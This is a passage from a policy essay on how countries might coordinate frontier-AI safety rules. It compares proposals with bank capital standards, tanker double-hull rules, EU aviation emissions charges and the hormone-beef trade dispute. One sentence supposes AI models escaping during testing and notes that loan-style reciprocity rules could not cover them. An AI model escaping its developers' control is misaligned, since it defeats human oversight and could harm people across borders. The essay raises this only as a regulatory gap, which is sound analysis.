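Trager and colleagues propose combining market access with supervision in the country where the AI is developed. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforced them. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

Each certified country would license developers of frontier models, companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and the data centres that supply it. A developer would have to describe its data, training methods and hardware to its national regulator before building a model. That would fill the gap in sales rules, because an official with legal authority over the company would monitor training. Trade secrets would also stay in the country, because international inspectors would examine the regulator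 rather than the laboratory. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

The design borrows from aviation, where the United States can bar airlines from countries whose safety oversight falls short of international standards. Trager and colleagues suggest going further and making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often hesitate to punish a partner, each hoping that another will do it, but under this rule a member that failed to act would lose its own certificate. They acknowledge that fewer countries might join at the start, and that the departure of a few large markets could set off a chain of exits.

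The proposal allows stricter rules, and allied countries could agree on them among themselves. But Trager and colleagues warn that certification could become less attractive if leading states also insisted on doing their own monitoring of foreign companies. Suppose certification costs a country €50 million a year and gives its companies access to markets worth €80 million in profit. If the largest member, which accounts for half of that profit, admits only companies that its own inspectors have examined, certification alone is worth €40 million and the country has no financial reason to seek it.

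The same member could impose much tougher tests on developers at home without reducing the value of anyone's certificate. In this example, the member threatens the baseline by refusing to accept it at the border. Convention 108 suggests the threat is manageable, because countries kept joining after the EU had begun to demand more than membership. But joining probably required little of them, and the EU counted it in their favour. Licensing data centres and frontier developers would require far more.

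The bigger obstacle is that the United States might stay out. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, The Indian Express reported. If it did stay out, the members would have to refuse goods made with the help of American AI, and these would soon make up a large part of world trade. Certification would work far better for enforcing an agreement that the United States and China had already accepted than for pushing them into one.

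### A market of middle powers

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a safety agreement that could start without either country. In an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they urge countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. The group would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system, and would agree on a common agenda before the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

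A company has more reason to comply with a rule when several markets share it. The company in the earlier example would leave the EU if complying cost it €30 million a year, because it earned only €25 million there. If other countries where it earned another €20 million adopted the same rule and accepted the same tests, it would comply, spending €30 million to keep €45 million.

The proposal's main weakness is that the countries would have to be willing to do without the models. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers cannot build frontier AI themselves and that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts an intolerable security deficit. A developer that doubted the group's resolve could offer one member early access and wait for the others to give in. A country loses much less by refusing social media or a phone charger than by refusing the best available tool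 for finding vulnerabilities in its own software.

Rivalry between the suppliers gives the group some leverage. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* suggests that Washington and Beijing's competition for markets could strengthen countries such as India, because they can threaten to buy from the other side. This leverage helps the group enforce a safety rule only if it applies the rule to both sides. Members that switched to Chinese models that had not passed the tests would be no safer.

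Agreement within the group is also doubtful. India did not sign the leaders' appeal of September 2026, and Japan declined to sign the Paris Call, though neither text was binding. LaForge and Orr hope the group would encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) is more cautious about a similar ambition. It says Britain can lead on global guardrails through its G20 presidency but needs American and Chinese support.

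A group that began with incident reporting would risk less than one that began by excluding models, because developers would have little reason to withhold a product over a reporting requirement. Members could also gather evidence together before deciding on tougher conditions. Britain was considering a law to make reports of serious AI incidents compulsory, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). If Britain used the EU's definitions and forms, developers could send the same report to both.

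## Bank capital rules above the Basel minimum

Banking has had an agreed international minimum since 1988, and many countries require more. Supervisors collect detailed figures on every bank, so economists can calculate leakage, which was not possible in the studies of European privacy law. Banking also resembles frontier AI more closely than privacy does, because recklessness in one country can harm people in others. After the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, European governments had to rescue several of their own banks within weeks.

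### What bank capital does

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, mainly the money shareholders have paid in and the profits the bank has kept. The bank lends out this money like the rest of its funding but never has to repay it, so losses reduce the owners' stake before depositors lose anything.

Suppose two banks have each lent €100 million. One has €8 million of capital and owes €92 million to depositors and other lenders. The other has €10 million of capital and owes €90 million. If each bank loses €9 million on its loans, the first has €91 million of assets but owes €92 million, so it is insolvent. The second still has €1 million of capital.

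The extra safety costs money. If lenders to the bank want 4 per cent a year and shareholders want 10, the first bank pays €4.48 million for its funding and the second €4.60 million. The second must charge its borrowers about 0.12 percentage points more, or less if shareholders accept a lower return from a safer bank. Moving to the higher ratio can do more harm than maintaining it. A bank with €8 million of capital that suddenly needs 10 per cent, and cannot raise more, has to cut its lending from €100 million to €80 million.

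Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets rather than its total lending. A loan to a safe government may have a weight of zero and an ordinary business loan may count in full, so a bank that takes more risk needs more capital. In the example, every loan counts in full.

### A minimum that two countries started

The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 showed that many large banks had too little capital. But if a country raised its capital requirement alone, its banks risked losing business to foreign banks. In 1983 the US Congress told regulators to strengthen American banks' capital and to encourage other countries to do the same.

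In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard for bank capital. Foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein has argued that this pushed Japan and the continental Europeans to negotiate, and by July 1988 a dozen rich countries had agreed on a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent. This is some of the best evidence in any field that strict national rules can lead other countries to accept a stricter common standard. However, the two countries controlled the world's leading financial centres, and few governments other than the American one could apply similar pressure in AI.

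Each country carries out the Basel accord, which is not a treaty, through its own law. The 1988 text allowed national authorities to set capital requirements above the minimum, and later versions do too.

The Basel Committee is made up of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its current standard, Basel III, still sets the minimum for total capital at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. At least 4.5 points of this must be common equity, the strictest measure of the owners' money. Banks should also hold a further 2.5 points of common equity as a buffer. They may draw on it in bad times, but a bank that does so faces limits on paying dividends.

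Supervisors can also impose an extra requirement on a single bank. The IMF notes that the Basel framework gives them considerable discretion over these requirements and the buffers, and that countries use that discretion differently.

Some national additions later became part of the minimum. The United States and Canada had long limited banks' total borrowing, regardless of the risk weights of their assets. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added a similar limit to the common rules.

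### How much lending leaked in Britain

Before the crisis, Britain's bank supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank. These minimums ranged from 8 to 23 per cent and averaged 10.8 per cent. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) examines how lending responded when the FSA changed a bank's minimum, using confidential records from 1998 to 2007.

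Aiyar and colleagues had to separate the effect of a capital requirement from its causes. If the FSA had raised requirements for banks whose loans were going bad, those banks might have cut lending anyway. But the FSA concentrated its reviews on banks' organisation, systems and reporting, and Aiyar and colleagues found that changes in bad loans did not predict changes in a bank's requirement. They also accounted for demand for loans by tracking employment in the 14 sectors the banks lent to. They could not definitively rule out other causes, but this is still stronger evidence than a comparison of lending before and after a new law.

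Aiyar and colleagues found that when a bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, growth in its lending to non-financial businesses fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. The study left out mortgages. Banks seem to have met the higher ratio by restraining their lending, since the amount of capital they held did not rise significantly.

Foreign banks in Britain faced different capital rules depending on their legal form. A subsidiary was a separate British company and had to meet the FSA's requirement, while a branch was part of the foreign bank and followed its home country's requirement, typically 8 per cent. When higher requirements led British-regulated banks to lend less, branches that served the same sectors lent more. On average, a 1 per cent fall in lending by the regulated banks led to a 3 per cent rise in lending by the branches.

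That doesn't mean that branches more than made up the difference, because they were much smaller. The leakage is the extra lending by branches divided by the lending that regulated banks gave up:

| | Regulated banks | Foreign branches |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the study | 104 | 173 |
| Average lending | £9.5 billion | £0.63 billion |
| Change in lending | Down 1 per cent | Up 3 per cent |
| Total change | Down £9.9 billion | Up £3.3 billion |

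£3.3 billion is about a third of £9.9 billion (Aiyar and colleagues put the figure at 32.9 per cent). About two-thirds of the effect remained, so the stricter rule still reduced lending, though by less than the FSA's figures on regulated banks would suggest.

The true leakage was probably higher, because the calculation leaves out foreign loans and bond sales, which some borrowers could use instead. Leakage could also be quite different in other countries, since few host as many foreign branches as Britain. Some of the shift may have happened within banking groups. In preliminary work, Aiyar and colleagues found signs that groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans to the branch. A frontier developer with laboratories in several countries could likewise assign work to the laboratory that faced the lightest rules.

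A loan that moves from a British bank to a foreign bank's branch in Britain does not pose quite the same risk to the country, because the foreign bank's home government would usually be the one that had to rescue it. Britain's own banks also had more capital for each pound they lent, even if total lending fell by less than the FSA might have wanted.

### Applying another country's requirement

Reciprocity under Basel III is meant to close this gap by having countries apply a host country's higher requirement to their own banks' lending there. Reciprocity is compulsory for the countercyclical buffer, an extra layer of common equity that a country can demand when credit grows dangerously fast. Basel III provides for a buffer of up to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and other countries need not match a higher rate. Governments announce increases up to a year ahead but can cut the buffer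 at once, according to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, which publishes each member's rate.

Each bank averages the buffer rates of the countries where its borrowers are, weighted by how much it lends in each. If a German bank has a quarter of its relevant lending in Norway, where the buffer is 2.5 per cent, and the rest in countries without one, it must hold an extra 0.625 per cent. On this part of the requirement, it has no capital advantage over a Norwegian bank when lending in Norway, because the Norwegian rate applies to both.

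The best evidence that this works comes from Chen and Friedrich (2021), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer and International Bank Lending*. They studied lending by the six largest Canadian banks in up to 94 countries from 2013 to 2019. After a country announced a one-point rise in its buffer, growth in the banks' cross-border lending to it fell by 12 to 17 percentage points. By contrast, an earlier study by Damar and Mordel found that Canadian banks lent more in a country when it tightened ordinary capital rules, which did not bind foreign banks.

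The contrast suggests that, under reciprocity, foreign banks add to the rule's effect instead of weakening it through leakage. The comparison is imperfect because the studies measured strictness differently and banks may respond differently to a temporary buffer. Chen and Friedrich also found that large banks protected their cross-border lending better than small ones did, apparently by changing how much they lent to their own foreign offices.

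Companies can also get around the buffer, and reciprocity does not bind them. In *When foreign capital buffers come home*, Imbierowicz, Loeffler and colleagues followed German multinationals with subsidiaries in ten European countries that introduced buffers between 2014 and 2019, while Germany's own buffer stayed at zero. For each percentage point of buffer, bank credit to the affected subsidiaries fell by about 10.6 per cent. Their German parents replaced all of the lost credit with loans from within the group and then borrowed more in Germany, about 4 per cent more from banks and 15 per cent more from other lenders. The parents' estimated risk of default rose by roughly a quarter.

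The buffer had therefore moved some of the risk to Germany. Many small companies have no foreign parent and cannot do this, so the result does not show that buffers fail in general. It does show that risk can leak by another route when regulators close the obvious one. In *Banks and capital requirements*, Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues (2026) found another route, in which banks insure their loans against default. A one-point rise in the buffer cut the uninsured share of a loan by about 53 percentage points. The insurance makes the bank safer if the insurer can bear the loss, but the supervisor may not know where the risk has gone.

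Reciprocity may also distort how strictly countries set their rules. In Bahaj and Malherbe's model in *The Cross-Border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, it makes countries compete for a limited supply of bank capital. Each country then tends to set its buffer higher in normal times, and lower in bad times, than the countries would choose together. National discretion can therefore lead to rules that are too strict, as well as to the weak rules that the race models predict.

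### Sweden and Switzerland

Sweden announced in November 2011 that its four largest banks would need common equity of 12 per cent of risk-weighted assets from 2015. Basel III would eventually require 7 per cent, including the standard buffer. In October 2018 Nordea, the biggest of the four, moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki.

Nordea's departure from Sweden is the clearest case of a large bank leaving a strict country, but capital requirements were only part of the reason. Nordea wanted the same supervisor as its rivals in the euro area. It also expected to save about €1 billion, largely on fees for deposit insurance and for a fund that deals with failing banks. Sweden had been planning to raise the fee for that fund.

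Nordea kept its Swedish borrowers when it moved its headquarters from Sweden to Finland. Shortly afterwards, Sweden changed the legal basis of its extra capital requirement for mortgages so that other EU countries could apply it to their own banks' Swedish lending, and Finland did. Sweden lost direct authority over the group, but part of its stricter rule still applied to Nordea's Swedish mortgages.

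Extra capital can also help a country in a crisis. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Sweden cut its countercyclical buffer from 2.5 per cent to zero so that banks could keep lending. Countries that had never built up a buffer could not do this. More direct evidence comes from Slovenia, where the central bank had in effect made banks hold extra capital before the 2008 crisis. A study by Sivec and colleagues, summarised by Chen and Friedrich, found that firms whose banks had one percentage point more of this capital received 11 percentage points more credit during the crisis.

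Switzerland's experience has been less reassuring. In 2013 it introduced an extra capital requirement for mortgages, and Chen and Friedrich describe two studies of its effects. Basten found that the banks most exposed to mortgages raised their prices and lost new business to less exposed banks, but total mortgage lending did not slow. Auer and Ongena found that banks made up for slower growth in their mortgage lending by lending more to businesses, especially small and risky ones. The risk stayed in Switzerland but moved to loans the rule did not cover.

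Switzerland also set requirements well above the Basel minimum for its largest banks after rescuing UBS in 2008. These requirements did not save Credit Suisse. The bank reported common equity of 14.1 per cent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, and less than three months later the government arranged its sale to UBS. Customers had withdrawn money very quickly, which capital rules only indirectly prevent. There was also a weakness in the parent company that was not visible in the group's capital ratio. The parent had financed its stakes in foreign subsidiaries partly with debt, so its capital shrank when those stakes lost value.

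The Swiss government therefore wants UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with common equity. If the parent bank valued a subsidiary at $10 billion, it would need $10 billion of common equity against that subsidiary, so writing the subsidiary off would not use up capital that protects the rest of the bank. Parliament has been moving towards 90 per cent, which would leave $1 billion uncovered in this example.

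The upper house chose 90 per cent by 29 votes to 16 in September 2026, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). UBS had wanted a gentler compromise. Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026) reported that the bank's chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, had called it "bearable" to meet part of the requirement with bonds that absorb losses in a crisis.

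On 24 November a committee of the lower house also backed 90 per cent, by 13 votes to 12. It rejected the government's proposal of 100 per cent by 17 to 7, and a large minority preferred 80, according to Realtid's *Bakslag för UBS*. UBS estimates the plan would require about $16 billion of additional capital.

The full lower house was due to debate the plan on 16 December. If it changes the text, the plan will return to the upper house, which would prolong the dispute into 2027, according to The Business Times' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS* (2026). The Social Democrats have indicated they could seek a referendum if parliament softens the rules.

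UBS may still move its headquarters out of Switzerland. Two insiders said that management was considering whether the requirements justified the move, and the bank plans to set out its options in early February, according to aktiencheck.de's *UBS Aktie SMI Verlierer am Mittag* (2026). Realtid reported that Artisan Partners, an American investor in UBS, urged the bank in October to leave, claiming that the rules could cost shareholders $36 billion.

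Such threats do not always lead to a move. HSBC spent about ten months considering whether to leave London and decided in February 2016 to stay, after the British government promised to reduce its tax on banks' balance sheets. The possibility of losing UBS may also have helped lower the Swiss requirement from 100 per cent to 90, though lawmakers had other reasons to compromise. Neither the upper house nor the committee had given the bank what it wanted.

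If UBS left, Switzerland would lose tax revenue and jobs, but it would no longer have to rescue the group if it failed. UBS's assets are worth roughly twice Switzerland's annual economic output. A country that drives away a frontier AI developer gets no comparable relief, because a dangerous model can still harm it from abroad.

### Why countries postponed the last Basel III rules

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on the final part of Basel III. Many large banks use their own models to calculate risk weights, and the new rules limit how far those models can lower a bank's capital requirement. They also change how banks measure the risk of trading in shares, bonds and other securities. Countries were supposed to introduce the rules from January 2022. The committee moved that date back by a year because of the pandemic, but most countries missed the new date too.

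| Jurisdiction | What it did | Main reason officials gave for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Introduced most of the rules from 2023, then in February 2025 suspended further tightening of the limit on banks' models | Uncertainty about when other countries would act |
| European Union | Introduced most of the rules in January 2025 but postponed those on trading to 2026 and then 2027 | Fair competition with banks in countries that were late |
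| Britain | Announced in January 2025 that it would wait until January 2027 | More time to learn what the United States would do |
| United States | Published a draft in July 2023 but had no final rule by the end of 2025 | Revision of the draft after heavy criticism |

Canada, the EU and Britain all delayed implementing the final Basel rules because other countries, above all the United States, had fallen behind. In their announcements, none of them blamed a country for going beyond the agreement. Switzerland brought in the final rules in January 2025 and kept its own additions, and no government gave that as a reason to wait.

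EU law already let the Commission postpone the trading rules if foreign competitors did not face similar ones. This clause resembles the conditional restraint that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in banking it let one country's delay spread to others. The EU limited the damage by applying the condition to the trading rules and bringing most of the other rules into force.

The American delay gives critics of stricter rules a better argument. Regulators estimated their 2023 draft would raise large banks' common equity requirements by about 16 per cent. Opponents, including Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that parts of it went beyond what Basel required. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version that would have raised the biggest banks' requirements by about 9 per cent, but regulators did not adopt that either.

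An attempt to exceed the baseline may therefore have delayed the baseline, first in the United States and then in countries that were waiting for the United States to act. But banks also fought the parts that Basel required, so a draft that copied the agreement exactly might have stalled too. A government that wants to go further can reduce this risk by adopting the common minimum first and proposing its additions separately.

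### What supervisors can compare

The Basel Committee checks whether its members have implemented the rules they agreed to. Since 2012, experts from other countries have compared each member's rules with the common text and published a grade on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. A stricter national rule does not lower the grade, but it also does not make up for a gap elsewhere. The Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* extends these reviews to the rules agreed from 2017 onwards.

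In December 2014, Basel Committee reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant" and the United States "largely compliant". Countries have often corrected their rules during a review to get a better grade. Peer review makes weak rules hard to hide, but the committee cannot punish countries for keeping them, and the EU kept some of its exceptions for years.

Frontier AI has no such reviews, so nobody publishes an official grade of whether Canada or France has implemented what it endorsed in the Paris Call. Reviews would not need a treaty, since the Basel accords are not binding, but the reviewers would need a text precise enough to compare with national law. They could start with incident reporting, because it is fairly easy to check whether a country requires reports, from whom and by when.

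AI regulators also lack a common measure of safety. Bank supervisors can compare ratios of capital to risk-weighted assets and tell that a 10 per cent requirement is stricter than an 8 per cent one. The ratio is imperfect, and countries negotiated the 2017 rules partly because banks' models gave very different weights to similar loans. The computing thresholds in European and Californian law help determine which developers have duties, but they do not measure how safe a model is. Without a unit for risk, nobody can repeat the British calculation for AI and work out what share of the risk that a rule removed from one laboratory has reappeared in another.

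Bank supervisors also have far better access to the firms they oversee than AI regulators do. The FSA received regular figures from every bank it regulated and could set each bank's minimum capital requirement in a private letter. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers but has few staff to check them, and most governments have no legal right to inspect a frontier developer. Reciprocity would require still more access, because an American regulator would need the authority to examine an American developer before it could hold that developer to Europe's testing standard when serving European customers.

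Even with that authority, reciprocity would not cover models that escape during tests. Regulators use the borrower's location to determine which country's requirement applies to a loan, but an unsold model has no customer whose location they could use.

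## Oil tankers, airline emissions and hormone-treated beef

The Basel accord lets countries demand more than its minimum, but other international bodies have been less tolerant of stricter national rules. The United States and the European Union each set stricter rules for oil tankers than those agreed internationally, and the international minimum rose three times. The EU then tried to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions, but other countries forced it to back down and later agreed on a much weaker global scheme. The EU's ban on hormone-treated beef brought twelve years of trade sanctions, which changed neither the ban nor the international standard.

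### Double hulls for tankers

A double-hulled tanker has two layers of steel between its oil and the sea, while a single-hulled tanker has one. The two layers have a space between them, so a collision that tears the outer one need not spill any oil. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for tankers through a treaty called MARPOL, which did not require double hulls before 1990. The United States had proposed double bottoms in the 1970s, but other governments refused and settled for ballast tanks placed to shield part of the cargo.

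In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress responded in August 1990 with the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers trading in American waters to have double hulls and gradually excluded older ships without them. That November the United States proposed an international requirement, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). The International Maritime Organization adopted one in March 1992 for tankers ordered after 6 July 1993.

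The international rule was weaker than the American one. It allowed a mid-deck design, which relies on water pressure to push oil out of a damaged tank into other tanks. It also let most old ships keep operating for longer. A large single-hulled tanker delivered in 1977 had to stop using most American ports in 2000, but could trade elsewhere until 2007 if it met interim requirements.

The United States was the only country to reserve its position on the new rules, mainly because it did not accept that mid-deck ships were as safe, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO Group Approves Enhanced Design Rules for Tankers* (1992). It therefore declined to be bound by a baseline it had prompted, but the other countries still adopted it. The IMO's procedure helped, because the amendment would take effect automatically unless countries with half the world's tanker fleet objected.

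The weaker international baseline also undermined the stricter American rule. Until 2015 the Act let single-hulled tankers unload at an offshore deepwater port or into smaller vessels in designated areas. The National Research Council concluded that this exemption and the longer international timetable had together virtually nullified the American age limit for large single-hulled tankers.

### Europe's faster timetable

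A country generally cannot require double hulls on foreign ships that only pass its coast. But ships have no general right to enter a foreign port, so a government can make a double hull a condition of entry (Ringbom 2016, *The European Union and International Maritime Law*). A small country that did this might lose ships to its neighbours. The United States and the EU could do it because few shipowners can afford to avoid their ports. About a third of the world's shipping starts or ends its voyage at an EU port.

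*The EU and Marine Environmental Policy* (Carpenter, 2012) reports that European officials worried that tankers no longer welcome in America would work in Europe instead. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a single-hulled tanker almost 25 years old, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Three months later the European Commission proposed phasing out single-hulled tankers on a timetable close to the American one. If the officials' worry was justified, the displacement of tankers to Europe helped the American rule spread, by giving Europe a reason to adopt a similar one.

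In December 2000, EU transport ministers threatened to ban single-hulled tankers unilaterally if the IMO did not act, according to Marine Link's *EU Passes Ban On Single Hull Tankers* (2001). The IMO agreed on a faster worldwide phase-out in April 2001. After the EU accepted minor compromises, its regulation matched the international rule.

The next disaster came in November 2002, when the *Prestige* sank off north-western Spain carrying 77,000 tonnes of fuel oil. A stricter EU timetable took effect on 21 October 2003, while the IMO was still considering the EU's proposals. Marine Link's *EU Regulation on Single-Hull Oil Tankers Sparks Concern* (2003) reported that William O'Neil, the IMO's secretary-general, objected to the timetable's "unilateral character" and said the IMO had already agreed to hold a special meeting on the subject.

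At that meeting, in December, the IMO brought forward the final date for the oldest category of tankers from 2007 to 2005 and for the others from 2015 to 2010, with exceptions. The Commission's vice-president, Loyola de Palacio, said that this "closes the gap" with European law, according to FreightWaves' *European Commission welcomes IMO tanker decision*. The two timetables differed for about 18 months, until the international one took effect in April 2005.

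### Whether the laws or the spills moved the IMO

Each of these changes followed both an accident and a unilateral law or threat, so their effects are hard to separate. However, accidents alone had not been enough to change the rules before. The *Amoco Cadiz* spilled about six times as much oil off Brittany in 1978 as the *Exxon Valdez* later did in Alaska, but the IMO did not require double hulls until nineteen months after Congress made them compulsory for tankers trading with the United States.

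The European evidence is strongest for 2001, when ministers threatened a ban and got a worldwide phase-out within four months. It is weaker for 2003, because O'Neil's account suggests that the IMO would have tightened its rules anyway. But the IMO called its special meeting to consider amendments proposed by EU members, who had already finished their own law. The spills probably made governments want to act, but the European laws explain much of the timing and content of the IMO's rules.

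Carpenter gives the EU most of the credit and writes that the IMO took no action in response to the American law. The National Research Council contradicts this, tracing the IMO's 1992 rules to the American proposal. Ringbom adds that the EU's first timetable closely followed the American one. The United States therefore influenced the IMO directly in 1992 and again through Europe a decade later.

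The *Prestige* also shows why a worldwide rule was worth having. The Commission claimed that its original proposal, which the EU had softened to reach agreement, would have retired the ship two months before it sank. That is doubtful, because the ship was carrying oil from Russia and Latvia, neither then in the EU, towards Singapore. The EU could have closed its ports to it but could not have kept it from sailing past Spain. A rule that covers only AI sales would likewise miss models that are never sold.

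American spills fell sharply after 1990, but the National Research Council did not credit the double-hull rule, because the phase-out of single-hulled ships had barely begun. It thought the main reason might be tougher inspections by ports and by companies hiring tankers. Its engineering analysis projected that replacing single-hulled ships with double-hulled ones would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings, and cut the oil lost in such accidents by two-thirds.

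### Charging foreign airlines for carbon

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked rich countries to limit emissions from international flights through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency. By 2008 ICAO had set no binding limit, and that year the EU decided to include flights to and from Europe in its emissions trading system from 2012. The system caps total emissions, and companies must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit.

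An American airline flying from San Francisco to London would have needed allowances for the whole journey, including the part over the United States. Airlines would have received most allowances free at first, so the dispute was as much about sovereignty as about cost. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the law in December 2011. It reasoned that the law applied only to airlines that chose to use European airports, much as the tanker rules applied to ships that chose to use European ports.

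Other governments opposed the scheme. In February 2012 China's aviation regulator forbade Chinese airlines to join it without permission. The following month, Airbus's parent company said China was holding up orders for dozens of Airbus aircraft. The US Congress passed a bill letting the transportation secretary bar American airlines from taking part, and President Barack Obama signed it on 27 November.

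The Commission had already backed down on 12 November, when it proposed to "stop the clock" by exempting flights to and from countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is made up of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The EU said the exemption was meant to support negotiations at ICAO. Destination 2050, an alliance of European aviation companies, attributes it to the foreign reactions. Both explanations are plausible, because ICAO had just begun a new effort to reach agreement.

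ICAO's members agreed in October 2016 to create a global scheme, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). ICAO had produced little for years, and the threat of European charges probably hastened the agreement. But other governments also wanted a global scheme that would keep the EU from charging their airlines, and they had little reason to make it strict.

### How much weaker the global scheme is

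Under CORSIA, according to SWP (2026), a German foreign-policy institute, airlines buy credits from projects that are supposed to cut emissions elsewhere, and only for emissions above 85 per cent of the 2019 level. They do not have to reduce their own emissions. These offsets help the climate only if the projects would not have happened without the airlines' money, whereas the EU's cap limits the total that everyone in its system may emit.

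Suppose an airline emits a million tonnes a year, and the industry as a whole is back at its 2019 level. The airline needs a million allowances under the EU system but only 150,000 credits under CORSIA. If an allowance costs €80 and a credit €20, it pays €80 million under the EU system and €3 million under CORSIA. These prices are invented, but the airline would pay far less under CORSIA even if they were equal.

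CORSIA also covers only about 60 per cent of international aviation emissions, Euronews (2026) reported, citing a campaign group. EU law required the Commission to judge by July 2026 whether ICAO had strengthened the scheme enough, and set coverage of 70 per cent as one test. The Commission found that the scheme was not "yet" strong enough, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*.

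Despite that finding, the Commission proposed on 17 July to extend the EU system only partially. From 2029 the system would cover departures from the EEA to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. That range includes Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the main hubs of the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, India, Japan or Brazil. Airlines could deduct what they had paid under CORSIA, Argus Media reported. Flights to the poorest countries and to small island states would remain exempt, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026).

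The Commission first planned to cover every departing flight, but its transport, industry and trade officials feared for European airlines and expected retaliation, according to a Financial Times report cited in Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026). The campaign group Transport & Environment estimates that the proposal would leave out about 47 per cent of European aviation's emissions. The threats of 2012 seem to have influenced European law fourteen years later, although the United States never used its statute to bar an airline from taking part.

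The radius may also be unfair. A flight from Paris to Dubai would need allowances, but a much longer non-stop flight from Paris to Singapore would not. Exame reports that the Commission wanted to stop airlines from routing passengers through hubs such as Dubai to avoid the charge. But under the proposal, a traveller who changed planes in Dubai could pay more for carbon than one who flew non-stop. Gulf airlines could reasonably complain that the rule exempts the routes of countries powerful enough to retaliate.

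In its *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026*, ICAO argues that the extension would undermine "the only globally harmonized measure" for these emissions. According to a Council of the EU document, some EU governments also want the EU system to keep covering only flights within Europe, with CORSIA covering the rest. The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. GreenAir News reported that the Commission would review CORSIA again in 2032, and could then limit the EU system to flights within Europe again or extend it to all departures.

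EU pressure thus helped create a minimum that ICAO now uses to argue against going further. Similarly, if a strict country suspended its AI law in return for a weak global agreement, other governments might later use that agreement to argue against restoring the law.

### The ban on hormone-treated beef

Many American and Canadian ranchers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The EU banned the practice in the 1980s, along with imports of meat from treated animals. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that sets food standards, decided that several of the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. The vote was 33 to 29, with seven abstentions.

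Codex standards were voluntary, but they had just acquired legal importance. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which took effect in January 1995, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as contaminated food and disease. Under the agreement, a rule that conforms to an international standard is presumed lawful. Article 3.3 lets a country choose more protection if it can justify the rule scientifically, and Article 5.1 requires it to base the rule on a risk assessment. When the evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally, as long as it seeks more evidence and reviews the rule within a reasonable time.

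The United States and Canada challenged the ban. The first panel to hear the case read the agreement as requiring countries to follow international standards unless they could justify an exception, which would have made those standards close to a ceiling on protection. The WTO's appeal judges rejected that reading in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). They treated the choice of a higher level of protection as a right and accepted that a government may rely on a minority view among qualified scientists.

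ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* explains that the EU still lost because its ban was not rationally related to a risk assessment. The EU's studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not examine the risk from residues in the meat of animals treated to promote growth. The EU had submitted no assessment for one of the six hormones. The judges also overturned the panel's finding that the ban was disguised protection for European farmers.

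The EU kept the ban, so the United States asked to suspend trade concessions worth $202 million a year. The EU put the harm to American beef exports at no more than $53.3 million, according to the WTO. In July 1999, arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate for $116.8 million a year and Canada for C$11.3 million. The United States imposed 100 per cent duties on European products with an annual trade value of $116.8 million, the US Trade Representative's office recounts in *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*.

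The retaliation amounted to less than a tenth of one per cent of the EU's sales to the United States, but it was severe for some producers who had nothing to do with beef, such as the makers of Roquefort cheese. In 2003 the EU amended the ban and said that new research supported it. In 2008 the WTO's appeal judges declined to rule either that the amended ban was lawful or that the sanctions had to end.

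The two sides settled in 2009. The EU refused to change its rule but gradually opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, which in effect compensated American ranchers. The United States lifted its sanctions in 2011.

The international standard and the trade agreement also survived. But linking Codex to trade law made its decisions more contentious, because countries could now use its standards against each other in court. In 2012, Codex approved limits for another growth promoter, ractopamine, by 69 votes to 67 over European and Chinese opposition.

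### Whether trade law limits AI rules

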